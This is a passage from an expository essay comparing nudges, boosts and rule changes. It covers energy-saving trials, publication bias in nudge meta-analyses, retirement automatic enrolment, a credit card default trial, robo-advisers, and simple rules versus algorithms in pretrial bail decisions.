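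One possible explanation is that, by chance, the heavier users were assigned to the nudge group. Paunov and Grüne-Yanoff had planned for 50 people per group but recruited only 65 in total, because many students had stayed at home during the pandemic. They had no record of how much energy each person used before the trial, so they could not check for an imbalance. The timing of the gap makes this a real worry. If residents save energy by gradually learning tips, the gap should start small and widen, but it was already significant in the first four weeks. It was significant again in weeks 11 to 16 and in the final three weeks.

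The pattern within each group fits the theory better. Both groups reduced their electricity use over the first two months. The nudged residents' use then went back up within about four weeks, while the boosted residents' use stayed low and fell again towards the end. The nudges were still running when their effect wore off, so the residents had presumably got used to them.

The study also included a small test of whether the boost transferred to other ways of saving energy. The interventions covered only electricity for the first 12 weeks, so boosted residents might have used less warm water too if they had learned something general. There was no sign that they did. They also didn't do reliably better on a quiz about saving energy in the final survey, though only 31 people answered it. They opened far more tips than the others and became more confident in their ability to save energy.

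The main limitation of this evidence that boosts last is that the stickers stayed up throughout the trial. Stickers on the fridge door gave residents a new tip every week, in the place where they could use it, and also served as reminders. The results show that people can respond to this kind of help for seven months, but not what residents would have done once it stopped.

The newest field comparison involves Japanese rice farmers, who can reduce methane emissions by leaving their paddies drained for longer in mid-season. Sasaki and colleagues randomised groups of farmers in a trial that appears in New Economics Papers' *Nudge and Boosting* (2025). The nudge, a message comparing farmers' methane emissions, had a clear positive effect among those who farm as a community. The boost, technical guidance about farmers' worries over changing methods, shifted what they intended to do in future.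 Intentions are weaker evidence than drained fields, so the trial doesn't settle which works better.

### What a nudge leaves behind

There is much better evidence on the other half of the claim, that nudges fade. Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues (2026), in *Do The Effects of Nudges Persist?*, analysed 38 randomised experiments on the Home Energy Report, a letter that compares a household's electricity use with its neighbours'. The company Opower ran these experiments with American energy providers.

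The researchers tracked electricity use in homes after residents who had been getting the letters moved out and the letters stopped. If these homes still used less electricity than comparable homes that never got letters, the saving had to come from something in the building, such as efficient light bulbs or draught-proofing, rather than from the former residents' habits.

Call the saving from habits H and the saving from technology K. Using nearly 140,000 homes whose first resident moved, they found:

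- before the move, H + K = 2.14% of electricity use;
- after the move, K = 1.11%.

Habits therefore account for 1.03%, and technology accounts for the rest, which is 52% of the total. The estimate of technology's share is imprecise, with a 95% range from roughly 26% to 78%.

The calculation assumes that the letters did not affect who moved out, that they did not affect what kind of person moved in, and that the new technology stayed in the home. The first assumption is easy to believe, since homes with and without letters changed hands at almost identical rates. The second is plausible too, since buyers rarely know a home's electricity use, let alone whether the last owner got a letter about it. If the third is wrong because some people took their bulbs with them, the true share for technology would be higher than 52%.

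Brandon and colleagues did not observe the bulbs, but two patterns support their explanation. In homes with electric heating, where draught-proofing saves electricity, the letters had a larger effect, and most of the extra saving continued after the resident moved out. In rented homes, where tenants have less reason and less freedom to install things, the researchers detected no saving after the tenant left. An earlier study found that utilities' efficiency schemes explained at most 2% of the letters' long-term effect, but that figure probably missed small purchases, which often don't go through such schemes.

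Nobody tracked the residents after they moved, so the half of the savings that Brandon and colleagues attribute to habits may have lasted or may have disappeared within weeks. A change in the house definitely outlasted the letters, and it saved electricity for a new resident whom nobody had nudged or taught.

The same explanation helps explain why the effects of other nudges that compare people with their peers last longer for some behaviours than for others. Brandon and colleagues collected studies of how much of the effect remains a year after such nudges stop, extrapolating where a study had not measured that far. On average, 65% remained for energy and water use, compared with 4% for charitable giving, saving, voting and complying with rules. A household can keep saving energy and water after a single purchase, such as an efficient shower head, but a donor has to decide to give again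 every year.

I think this distinction does more work than the one between nudges and boosts.

Nurses have to clean their hands again at every bed, whatever prompted them at the last one, so a poster's effect doesn't last after it comes down. An efficient bulb, by contrast, keeps saving electricity whether a social comparison or a lesson on reading the meter prompted the purchase. The letters also contained energy-saving tips similar to those Paunov and Grüne-Yanoff used as their boost, so some of the lasting effect may come from teaching.

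Most evaluations of the letters leave out the cost of bulbs and draught-proofing. Brandon and colleagues estimate that including this cost lowers the net benefit by about 14% to 56%.

Mehic's *How Effective is Nudging in the Long Run?* (2026) pooled 140 effects of environmental nudges from 42 publications. The effects shrank over time but remained significant up to 60 days after the intervention, after which they varied increasingly between studies. *Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions* reports a 14-month experiment in which informative and supportive newsletters did not reduce how much meat people reported eating on average, although people who already ate little of it cut down moderately.

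### Nudge effects outside the journals

Whether an effect lasts matters less if it was tiny at the start. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) compared nudge trials in academic journals with every eligible trial run by two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science to government services. The units shared all their results, including the failures.

| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
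|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| People | about 505,000 | over 23 million |
| Median number of people per nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Take-up without a nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average gain from a nudge | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

The size of the trials explains a good deal of this gap. The median published trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect was at least 6.3 points. By the usual formula, an estimate from a trial of that size has to reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 1.4 points, most such trials will miss it, and those that detect it will overstate it at least threefold. For the median nudge-unit trial, the threshold for significance is about 0.6 points.

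This would do no harm if researchers published everything. But DellaVigna and Linos estimate that trials without a significant result were only about a tenth as likely to be published as trials with one. Correcting for this lowers the journal average to 3.2 points, with a wide margin of error. In their final analysis, they attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. For example, the academic trials more often involved contact in person, while the government units mostly sent letters and emails.

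The 1.4 points are an average for reminders, simpler letters and similar messages. DellaVigna and Linos left out defaults, which the units hardly ever tested. Defaults, such as automatic enrolment in pensions, tend to have larger effects. A gain of 1.4 points can also be well worth having when rewording a letter the government was going to send anyway costs almost nothing.

In *Scaling Nudges*, Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025) used 123 trials with over 20 million people to look for other reasons why nudges have smaller effects at scale. They point to how motivated people already were and to substitution between ways of doing the same thing. For example, some people who book a vaccination through a link in a text message would otherwise have booked by phone, so a trial that counts only bookings through the link will exaggerate how many extra people got vaccinated.

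Some of the published figures are wrong. The research blog Data Colada traced one to a trial in school cafeterias, where some schools displayed fruit and vegetables more attractively, some hired a professional chef, and some did both. Displaying the food better raised consumption by 3%. But the journal version of DellaVigna and Linos's analysis also included a 27% gain from comparing schools that did both with schools that did neither, which wrongly attributes the chef's effect to the nudge.

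### Is the average nudge worth anything?

A larger dispute began with a 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues, which combined 447 effects from 212 publications. They reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who got the nudge would do better than one who did not about 62% of the time.

Two teams reanalysed the data, correcting for publication bias. One found an average of about zero. The other found 0.04, which corresponds to about 51%, and titled its paper "No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias".

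Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes this reading. Both corrections assume that the true effects of different nudges follow a symmetrical bell curve. In the published data, 91% of effects are positive, most of them small, with a long tail of large ones. A bell curve centred near zero can fit this only if there are almost as many harmful nudges as helpful ones and researchers have left most of the harmful ones unpublished. The models cannot distinguish this from a case in which most nudges do very little, a few do a lot and hardly any do harm, because the published data would look much the same.

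That is a strong objection to the headline estimate of zero, but the alternative figures in the same review are less persuasive. The review averages the positive half of each fitted curve and gets 0.26 and 0.44, the second almost identical to the original 0.43. But the positive half of any bell curve centred on zero has a positive average, about 0.8 times the spread. With a spread of 0.3, that is already 0.24. These averages describe only the nudges that work, and a policymaker choosing a nudge doesn't know in advance whether it will be one of them.

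The review also shows that some of the effect sizes are not very meaningful. The largest it examines, 3.08 standard deviations, comes from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Everyone who finished the dish got the same score, so the scores varied very little, which inflated the effect. Measured by calories for the whole meal, the effect was about 0.8 standard deviations. It is also questionable whether studies of bigger portions should be averaged with studies of reminder letters.

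For someone deciding what to do, the differences between kinds of nudge matter more than the average effect. *Small on average* (Busch, 2026) reports on a meta-analysis of 110 studies of food choices and food waste, with more than 2.4 million observations. Average effects were small, but changing the default or what was available consistently worked better than information campaigns and labels.

No comparable average seems to exist for boosts alone. The closest comes from *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025), which combined 269 meta-analyses covering 6,327 randomised trials in health, finance and sustainability. The researchers include Hertwig, who helped originate boosting. The average effect was 0.173 before correcting for publication bias and 0.063 afterwards, with much unexplained variation. These figures pool incentives, nudges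 and boosts, so they can't be used to compare the three.

Estimates for boosts have not yet had the kind of scrutiny that cut the estimates for nudges, and there is little reason to expect them to stay as large if they do. The student residence trial had about 22 people per group, compared with 484 in the median published nudge trial. Benefits found in small trials tend to shrink in larger replications.

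## Retirement saving by education, default and managed portfolio

People who save for retirement through work have to decide how much of their pay to put aside and what to invest it in. Earlier generations had less to decide, because their employers more often promised them a fixed pension. Governments, employers and banks have tried education, defaults and managed portfolios for these two decisions, often with tens of thousands of people. Much of the evidence comes from the American 401(k), a workplace account into which employees pay a share of their salary. Many employers *match* part of what the employee pays in, for instance adding 50 cents per dollar.

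### Two verdicts on financial education

*Financial Literacy, Financial Education and Downstream Financial Behaviors* (Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer, 2013), a meta-analysis of 201 studies, is the most influential case against teaching people about money. In 90 of the studies, people had received some financial education, which explained only 0.1% of the variation in their later financial behaviour, such as saving, investing and managing debt. In the other 111, researchers tested people's financial knowledge, which explained 1.8% of the variation in their behaviour.

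The second, larger figure is a poor guide to what a course would achieve. Fernandes and colleagues surveyed two groups of about 500 American adults and found, as others had, that people who knew more about finance behaved more prudently. But knowledge no longer predicted four of the five behaviours in one survey, and three of the five in the other, once they accounted for numeracy, willingness to take investment risks, confidence in looking for financial information, and the habit of planning how to use money. People who like to plan may both save more and pick up more facts about compound interest. If so, teaching the facts to someone who doesn't plan would do little.

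Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues (2022) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Financial education affects financial knowledge and downstream behaviors*. They pooled 76 randomised experiments with over 160,000 people and found that financial education improved both knowledge and behaviour, with an average effect on behaviour of about 0.1 standard deviations.

Part of the disagreement comes from the units, because an effect sounds smaller as a share of variation explained than in standard deviations. With equal groups, an intervention that explains 0.1% of the variation has an effect of about 0.06 standard deviations. The later average of 0.1 standard deviations would explain only 0.25%. Neither effect is large, and they are closer than the two abstracts suggest.

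The gap between the two reviews is wider for randomised trials. The earlier review had only 15, and their average effect was equivalent to about 0.02 standard deviations, which was indistinguishable from zero. The later one included at least 61 trials that the earlier one did not. The two teams also averaged the results differently. Fernandes and colleagues weighted each study by its precision, so the largest studies dominated. This is the best method if every course has the same true effect, but their own tests showed that effects varied far more than chance would explain. Kaiser and colleagues allowed the true effect to differ between courses, which gives small trials more weight.

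It is not obvious which estimate is better for someone deciding whether to fund a course. If small trials look good because of publication bias, giving them more weight exaggerates the benefit. But if the large trials tested minimal courses, such as a newsletter for a whole workforce, their results are weak evidence about what a good course would do. On balance, the newer estimate deserves more weight because it draws on many more experiments, though it averages the effects of very different courses.

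Fernandes and colleagues also found that the benefit was smaller in studies that measured behaviour longer after the teaching. Even 24 hours of instruction had no detectable effect after about a year and a half, and an hour of teaching just before a decision had as much effect as 12 hours given ten months earlier. They recommend "just in time" education, such as a short lesson on pensions in the week when an employee has to choose one. The estimate of decay is rough, because it comes from fewer than 35 papers and compares different courses at different delays instead of following the same people. The advice is still sensible, but a lesson this close to the choice works much like a decision aid.

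### What to teach

A course can also fail because it teaches the wrong thing. Drexler, Fischer and Schoar (2014), in *Keeping It Simple*, worked with a bank in the Dominican Republic that lends to very small businesses. They randomly assigned 1,193 of its clients to a standard accounting course, a course in rules of thumb, or no course.

Many owners mix the shop's money with the household's and so don't know whether the shop makes a profit. The accounting course taught them how to calculate profits. The other course taught them to keep the shop's and the household's money in separate drawers, to move money between the drawers only with a written IOU, and to count what is in the business drawer at the end of the month.

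Owners who were offered the rules of thumb became about 10 percentage points more likely to keep accounts, calculate monthly revenue and separate the two budgets. They also made fewer errors when reporting their sales and profits, which a wish to please the interviewer would not explain. Their revenues rose by 0.11 standard deviations on a combined index, with the clearest gain in bad weeks. The accounting course had no significant effect on any of these outcomes.

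In a direct comparison of the two courses, the difference in business practices was not statistically significant across all clients. It was significant among those who started with less skill or worse habits, who gained more from the simple rules. Drexler and colleagues also gave some clients in both courses extra hands-on practice, which did not help, so the simplicity of the rules probably mattered more than the chance to repeat them. Some of the added revenue came from untrained competitors nearby, whose sales fell slightly.

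These were shopkeepers managing cash, so the result may not carry over to pensions. But it suggests what a pension lesson might look like. "Pay in at least enough to get the full match" is easier to act on than an explanation of compound interest, and it suits most employees who expect to stay long enough to keep the match. The drawers may also have worked for a reason unrelated to understanding. An owner who sets them up has in effect rearranged her own choices, because they make it awkward to spend the shop's money on groceries.

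### Automatic enrolment

Under *automatic enrolment*, the employer picks a contribution rate and a fund, tells new employees about them, and gives them a deadline to refuse or choose something else. The payroll office then deducts the money every month. Inertia now keeps people in the plan who would never have got round to joining it themselves.

A second default, *auto-escalation*, raises the contribution each year, usually by 1% of salary. It grew out of a scheme called Save More Tomorrow, in which employees commit part of their future pay rises to their pension. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff explain that the scheme uses *present bias*, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards. People find it easier to give up money they would receive next year than money they have today, and because the increase comes with a pay rise, their take-home pay may never fall.

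Automatic enrolment greatly increases participation. In the best-known study, by Madrian and Shea (2001), it raised participation among new employees from 49% to 86%. That gain of 37 percentage points compares with the 1.4 points that government nudge units typically get from letters and reminders. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) cites the study's result as a standard example of a successful nudge.

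However, participation is only an early step towards having enough money in old age, and for many people the default mainly brings forward a decision they would have made anyway. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, from the American economics research organisation NBER, tracks a group of employees hired before automatic enrolment. About 25% of them were participating after one month, and about 80% after 20 months.

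Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, tried to measure how much automatic enrolment and auto-escalation still raise saving after employees hired without them have caught up and people have changed jobs and taken money out. Several of these researchers had done much of the work that made automatic enrolment popular. They studied nine American firms that introduced one or both policies between 2005 and 2011, and compared about 62,000 employees hired in the year after the change with about 56,000 hired in the year before.

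Extrapolating from the first year, as early studies encouraged people to do, puts the average gain at 2.6% of income. With everything included, it was 0.6%. By type of policy, the full estimates were:

| Policy | Lasting gain, as a share of income |
|---|---|
| Automatic enrolment alone | 0.6% |
| Auto-escalation added to existing automatic enrolment | 0.2% |
| Both at once | 0.8% |

Low default rates are one reason defaults can raise total contributions only slightly. At one firm, the default raised the share of staff paying in by 72 percentage points, but the rate was only 2% of salary, so total contributions rose by just 1.6% of income. Another firm set its default at 5% but had the smallest gain in the first-year comparison, because its staff already saved a lot and the default seems to have kept some of them below the rate they would have chosen.

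Employees were also less passive than the theory of defaults assumes. Researchers had expected about 85% to accept auto-escalation, but in a wider set of 21 plans, only 43% accepted it on the first escalation date and 29% on the third. Most of those who accepted would have raised their contributions at a similar pace without it.

The rest of the loss happens when people leave their jobs. Many leave before they have *vested*, or worked long enough to keep the employer's match. Leavers also take out 42% of their balances in cash. Employers could close any account below $1,000 and post the owner a cheque, and nearly all of that money left the retirement system. Automatic enrolment creates many of these small accounts.

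### One worker with and without the default

The calculation of Choi and colleagues is simple enough to follow for a single person. They assume that savings grow by 5% a year and update the balance each month:

new balance = 1.05^(1/12) × old balance + c × (1 + m × v) / 12

Here c is the employee's contribution rate, m is the match per dollar, and v is the share of the match the employee keeps. The balance is in units of annual salary.

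A hypothetical worker earns $40,000 a year and leaves her job after two years. Her employer adds 50 cents for each dollar she saves, but employees keep this match only if they stay three years. If she is enrolled by default, she saves 3% of her pay from the start, or $100 a month. Without the default, she saves nothing for the first year and then joins at 4%, or about $133 a month.

| Point in time | With the default | Without the default | Difference |
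|---|---|---|---|
| After one year, counting the match | $1,841 | $0 | $1,841 |
| After two years, counting the match | $3,774 | $2,455 | $1,319 |
| On leaving, after losing the match | $2,516 | $1,636 | $880 |
| After taking out 42% in cash | $1,459 | $949 | $510 |

To compare people who stay for different lengths of time, Choi and colleagues convert the final balance into the constant contribution rate that would have produced it with no match and no withdrawals. Her rate is 1.7% of salary with the default and 1.1% without it, a difference of 0.6 points. This is close to their average partly by luck, since other assumptions would give different answers. For instance, if she had never joined on her own, the difference would be the full 1.7 points.

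People like that benefit most. Even after withdrawals and lost matches, automatic enrolment alone reduced the share of employees who ended up with no savings from the job by 12 percentage points. The extra 0.6% of income is not trivial when people save so little, since it is about a fifth of what employees saved without the default.

Nine firms are a small sample, and Choi and colleagues compared people hired in different years instead of randomising them. Clients of Vanguard, a large fund company, accept auto-escalation at higher rates. Using those rates would raise the combined estimate for both policies from 0.8% to 1.1% of income, still far below what the first-year results suggest.

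Automatic enrolment has a further drawback when workers move to a job where they have to sign up themselves. Choi and colleagues cite research by Choukhmane, who found that these workers become less likely to save in the new job. This doesn't happen when the next employer also enrols staff automatically. The default may have weakened their saving habit, or they may have reasonably felt that they had already saved.

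### A credit card nudge that left debt unchanged

Choi and colleagues report a large study in which extra unsecured debt offset about 20% of the pension savings that automatic enrolment created, although the people enrolled were also less likely to get into financial distress. A credit card trial shows what can happen when people are nudged to pay money they do not have.

British cardholders can set up an automatic payment for the minimum due, a fixed amount or the full balance. Those who choose the minimum tend to stay on it for years and pay a lot of interest. *The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers to Pay Down Credit Card Debt* (Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues, 2024) tested a remedy with 40,708 people who had just opened a card. For half of them, the enrolment page left out the minimum option, though they could still get the same result by entering a low fixed amount.

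As intended, the page reduced the share of people who set up automatic minimum payments, from 36.9% to 9.6%. After about six months, the share who paid exactly the minimum was 23% lower. But there was no significant fall in debt, on that card or across all the cards a person held. A regulator who looked only at the enrolment choices would have predicted a fall of roughly 4.5%.

Guttman-Kenney and colleagues traced this to three responses. Many people chose a fixed amount barely above the minimum. Some set up no automatic payment and so missed more payments. Others paid more automatically but made fewer extra manual payments.

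They were most likely short of cash. The researchers could see bank records for some of the cardholders, and half of these people had run their accounts down to about zero at some point in the 90 days before they opened the card. Their problem wasn't a poor decision strategy or a badly designed page, so a course on compound interest would probably have failed too. Some workers who empty their pension when they leave a job may also be short of cash. Someone who has just lost her wages may need the $1,459 for rent, even if withdrawing it looks like a mistake in a table of retirement balances.

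### Handing over the investments

So far the worker has only decided how much to save. Her choice of investments and the fees she pays can matter just as much. If she invests $100 a month for 30 years at a 5% annual return, she ends up with about $81,500. If fees reduce her return to 4%, she gets about $68,500, or 16% less. By comparison, raising her contribution from 3% to 3.6% of salary, the average gain from automatic enrolment, would add 20% to her final balance.

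Most people delegate the management of their portfolio. A *target-date fund* holds mainly shares when the saver is young and moves into bonds as retirement approaches, based only on the year of retirement. In *Target-date funds and portfolio choice in 401(k) plans* (2020), Mitchell and Utkus found that savers who used such funds held more shares, less cash and less of their own employer's stock. They estimated that low-cost funds could raise retirement wealth by as much as 50% over 30 years. This projection applies to people who would otherwise have invested badly, and it depends on shares continuing to do better than cash.

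Fernandes and colleagues describe target-date funds as smart defaults that adapt to only one or two facts about a person. Two 40-year-olds get the same investment mix even if one has a secure government pension and the other has nothing else. They argue that tailoring the choice properly takes a conversation, and that the saver has to know a little to take part in it.

Automated portfolio managers, or *robo-advisers*, ask more questions and then trade for the customer or recommend trades. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (2019), D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi studied a tool that an Indian brokerage offered its customers. Those who had held fewer than five stocks spread their money more widely after using it, took less risk and earned better returns. Those who had held more than ten traded more often and did no better on average. Customers chose whether to use the tool, so the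 evidence is weaker than a trial would provide. The results do fit the pattern in the Dominican Republic, where simple help did most for the people who started out worst.

A robo-adviser's advice may reflect the financial interests of the company that programs it. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged subsidiaries of the broker Charles Schwab over a robo-adviser that they had advertised as free of advisory fees. It kept part of each client's money in cash, which Schwab lent out at a profit. According to the SEC, the company's own analysis had shown that this much cash would leave clients worse off under most market conditions. Clients could see the cash in their portfolios but could not easily tell whether it was there for their benefit. Schwab paid $187 million to settle the case.

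Savers can use language models to have the conversation that Fernandes and colleagues had in mind. A saver can tell a model about her debts, her plans to move and her dislike of risk, ask why it recommends a fund, and ask again if she doesn't understand the answer. The conversation could be delegation, a decision aid or a lesson, depending on how she uses it.

In an early test, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025), in *Biased echoes*, asked language models for portfolios and found that following them would increase five kinds of risk for a private investor: the portfolios concentrated too much on particular countries and on particular industries, followed recent trends, relied too heavily on actively managed investments and cost too much. Instructions to correct these biases helped only partly. Newer models may well do better, and a model's portfolio can still be better than what a particular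 saver would have chosen alone. The advice is too recent for anyone to know how people who follow it will fare over a working life.

Besides the model's maker, the companies whose products it recommends can also create a conflict of interest by adapting to the model. Frey and Ethayarajh examined over six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. After the release of ChatGPT, the wording of new listings became considerably more informative about whether an AI model would select the product. A parallel study with people found little or no change in how useful the listings were to them. Frey and Ethayarajh also cite experiments in which AI agents responded more strongly than people did to choice architecture designed for people.

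The study looked at Etsy listings, not pension funds, and it does not show that sellers did this on purpose or that buyers lost money. But fund companies have much more to gain from a model's recommendation than Etsy sellers do. A saver who lets a model pick her fund avoids her own inertia, but whatever sways the model may then affect her choice.

### Changing savers or changing the system

In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2023), the psychologist Nick Chater and the economist George Loewenstein object to the whole approach. They distinguish policies that try to improve individual behaviour within existing rules (the "i-frame") from those that change the rules (the "s-frame"). Both had long supported i-frame policies, but they now argue that the results have been disappointing and that these policies draw attention and political support away from reforms that would work better. They add that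 companies that profit from the current rules have good reason to encourage a focus on individual behaviour, because it makes the problems of a badly designed system look like the fault of the people in it.

Retirement saving is one of their main examples. They think the problem began when American employers stopped promising pensions and left each worker to manage an account. Teaching workers about compound interest, or automatically enrolling them at a 3% contribution rate, leaves that arrangement in place and is meant to help them manage better within it.

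Some experimental evidence supports the claim that nudges displace stronger policies. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, found that people were less willing to back the tax when they could also choose to make green electricity the default. But the effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve. That suggests the damage comes from exaggerating what nudges do, which researchers can correct.

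Choi and colleagues have done so for automatic enrolment, and they partly agree with the objection. They still think automatic policies are probably good value because they cost so little. But for larger gains, they suggest making it harder to withdraw savings before retirement or making people save more, and they cite Chater and Loewenstein in support.

The evidence suggests that compulsory pension contributions raise total saving. Choi and colleagues cite an estimate by Chetty and colleagues that people offset about 30% of an increase in compulsory pension saving by saving less elsewhere or borrowing more, so about 70% of the increase is new saving. In Denmark, according to Frey and Ethayarajh, each dollar the government spent on tax subsidies for retirement saving produced only about one cent of extra saving, while automatic contributions were far more effective. Subsidies reward attentive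 savers, many of whom simply move money they had already saved.

A defender of nudges can fairly reply that the division between nudges and changes in the rules is not so clean. Automatic enrolment began as an experiment in a few firms and is now a legal duty for employers in several countries. This changed the rules for employers, but it is still a nudge for employees because they can opt out. Some governments that passed it could not have passed a scheme that made saving compulsory.

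Supporters of boosts reply that no system removes every decision. Even people with compulsory contributions have to decide whether to save more, whether to pay off a loan first, and how to draw on the money in old age. The right answers depend on facts about their lives that the pension authority doesn't have. This is a good reason to teach people something about money, but it doesn't answer the complaint that teaching has too often been the only help offered.

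For plan years starting in 2025 or later, the SECURE 2.0 Act in the United States requires most 401(k) plans set up after 29 December 2022 to enrol employees automatically and raise their contributions each year unless they opt out. Older plans are exempt, so a worker's default still depends on when her employer set up its plan. NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving* reports that by 2024 ten states had also passed laws requiring employers without a 401(k) to enrol their staff in an individual retirement account.

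Italy, Lithuania, New Zealand, Poland, Turkey and the United Kingdom have introduced automatic enrolment nationally. The British minimum contribution rose in stages from 2% to 8% of qualifying earnings without significantly more people opting out. This suggests that American defaults might also be raised without driving many workers out, although by then British workers who opted out also gave up an employer contribution of 3%. Australia requires employers to pay 12% of earnings into a pension, and employees can't opt out.

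Choi and colleagues also propose two changes for people who switch jobs. A worker's contribution rate could follow her to the next employer, and auto-escalation could depend on her age instead of restarting at the lowest rate with each new job. Workers could still opt out of both. Barring withdrawals until retirement would probably preserve more savings, but it would most hurt people like the cardholders who kept running out of cash.

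## Judges, simple rules and risk scores in pretrial release

When a judge makes a mistake about what happens to someone between arrest and trial, the defendant or the public suffers, whereas a saver who picks a bad fund loses her own money. Often nobody finds out that the judge's decision was wrong.

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes how police in Kentucky arrested Keith White in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set *cash bail*, the money a defendant must put down before leaving jail, at $7,500. White could not pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. The judge could instead have released him on a promise to return (*release on recognizance*). Judges choose between the two mainly by predicting whether the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. People can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and defendants in jail are more likely to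 plead guilty.

Many American courts give judges a *pretrial risk score*, a decision-support system that converts facts such as age and past convictions into points that predict this behaviour.

### The outcomes nobody sees

In a hypothetical court, a judge hears 100 cases, releases 80 defendants and jails 20. Twelve of the 80 miss a court date. An algorithm would also release 80 people, but it would jail ten of those the judge released and release ten of those she jailed.

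Court records show that 8 of the 70 people whom both the judge and the algorithm would release missed court, as did 4 of the 10 whom only the judge would release. But the 10 whom only the algorithm would release were in jail, so nobody knows whether they would have returned to court.

| How many of those ten would have missed court | Total missing court under the algorithm | Total missing court under the judge |
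|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 |
| 6 | 14 | 12 |
| 10 | 18 | 12 |

The same records are therefore consistent with the algorithm reducing missed court dates by a third or raising them by half. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. One way to estimate what the ten would have done is to assume they would have behaved like released defendants of the same age and with the same criminal record. If 20% of those defendants missed court, the estimate is that 2 of the ten would have. But the judge may have jailed them because of something that is not in the data, such as a plan to leave the state, in which case the estimate is too low.

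Courts that assign cases to judges at random offer a better solution. Suppose a strict judge gets 100 cases and releases 80 people, 12 of whom miss court. A more lenient judge gets 100 similar cases and releases 90 people, 16 of whom miss court. The algorithm then picks the ten riskiest of these 90 to jail. If 6 of the ten missed court, the algorithm has 10 missed dates among 80 releases, two fewer than the strict judge. This comparison uses only outcomes that really happened, but it can't be used to assess decisions about defendants whom even the most lenient judge jails.

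### Replacing the judge in a simulation

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on past cases and used differences in leniency between judges to estimate what a court would gain by releasing people in order of predicted risk. They tried a range of assumptions about how people whom even lenient judges jailed would have behaved if released. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reports that the model could have reduced misconduct, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing misconduct. These estimates come from past cases in which no court was following the model.

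The simulation also showed where judges went wrong. They released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They tended to release high-risk people who faced minor charges and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Stricter judges jailed more people at all levels of risk, rather than just the next riskiest defendants.

A model trained to imitate the judges did better than the judges did. It applied their own habits consistently. Some of the possible gain therefore comes from consistency, which doesn't require a sophisticated model.

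Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Using a model only where judges made such mistakes clearly improved on the judges alone. Whether replacing every decision was better depended on how the policymaker weighed needless detention against misconduct.

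### A checklist a judge could memorise

Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, asked how much of the gain a judge could get without a computer. They used 165,000 cases of nonviolent offences from a large American city, where the law told judges to consider only the risk of flight. Their rule uses two facts:

| Age | Points | Past failures to appear in court | Points |
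|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

The judge adds the two numbers and releases anyone with 10 points or fewer. With this cut-off, the table reduces to a shorter rule. The judge releases everyone who has never missed court, and releases people who have missed it once if they are at least 26, twice if they are at least 31, and more often only if they are at least 51.

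Jung and colleagues call their method for deriving such rules "select, regress and round":

1. *Select* a few facts that predict the outcome well. A standard statistical procedure can do this by adding one fact at a time, but for bail the researchers simply took two that were already known to matter.
2. *Regress* the outcome on those facts. This gives each fact a weight, β, for how much it changes the odds of missing court.
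3. *Round* the weights to whole numbers after rescaling them so that the largest is 10:

points = round(10 × β / largest β)

For example, if four or more past failures had a weight of 1.5 and being under 21 had a weight of 1.2, they would get 10 and 8 points.

By their estimate, the rule would release 84% of defendants on recognizance, compared with the judges' 69%, while the rate of missed court dates would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. The number of people asked for bail would halve. At every cut-off, the rule did almost exactly as well as a complex model that used 64 facts about each case.

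Simple rules do not always come this close to the complex model. On 22 other datasets, Jung and colleagues measured how often each method ranked a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Rules that used at most five facts did so 87% of the time on average, and the complex model did so 92% of the time.

The bail estimates depend on a statistical model to fill in unobserved outcomes. To test how much this mattered, the researchers assumed that judges were responding to a hidden trait that doubled a defendant's odds of release and could also double or halve the odds of missing court. This typically changed the estimated share of people missing court by half a percentage point, and a trait with threefold effects changed it by about one point. These changes are small next to a 15-point rise in releases, although a judge who knows something more decisive about a particular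 defendant should use it.

The rule did better partly because judges were inconsistent. They released about half of the young defendants who had missed court at least four times, and about half of the older ones who had missed it once. Some judges released 50% of defendants and others more than 90%.

Many judges already seem to use short rules, so the problem isn't that they weigh too many things at once. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) discusses Dhami and Ayton (2001), who could reproduce British bail decisions with simple decision trees. In their experiment, a rule with only two factors gave the best fit for 75.5% of participants. Teaching judges a checklist might therefore mean replacing one short rule with a better one, which sounds easier than teaching them statistics.

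Jung and colleagues did not try to teach their rule to anyone. Some encouraging evidence comes from the military, where Banks, Gamblin and Hutchinson (2020) found that officers trained in simple heuristics decided as accurately as those trained in more complex methods.

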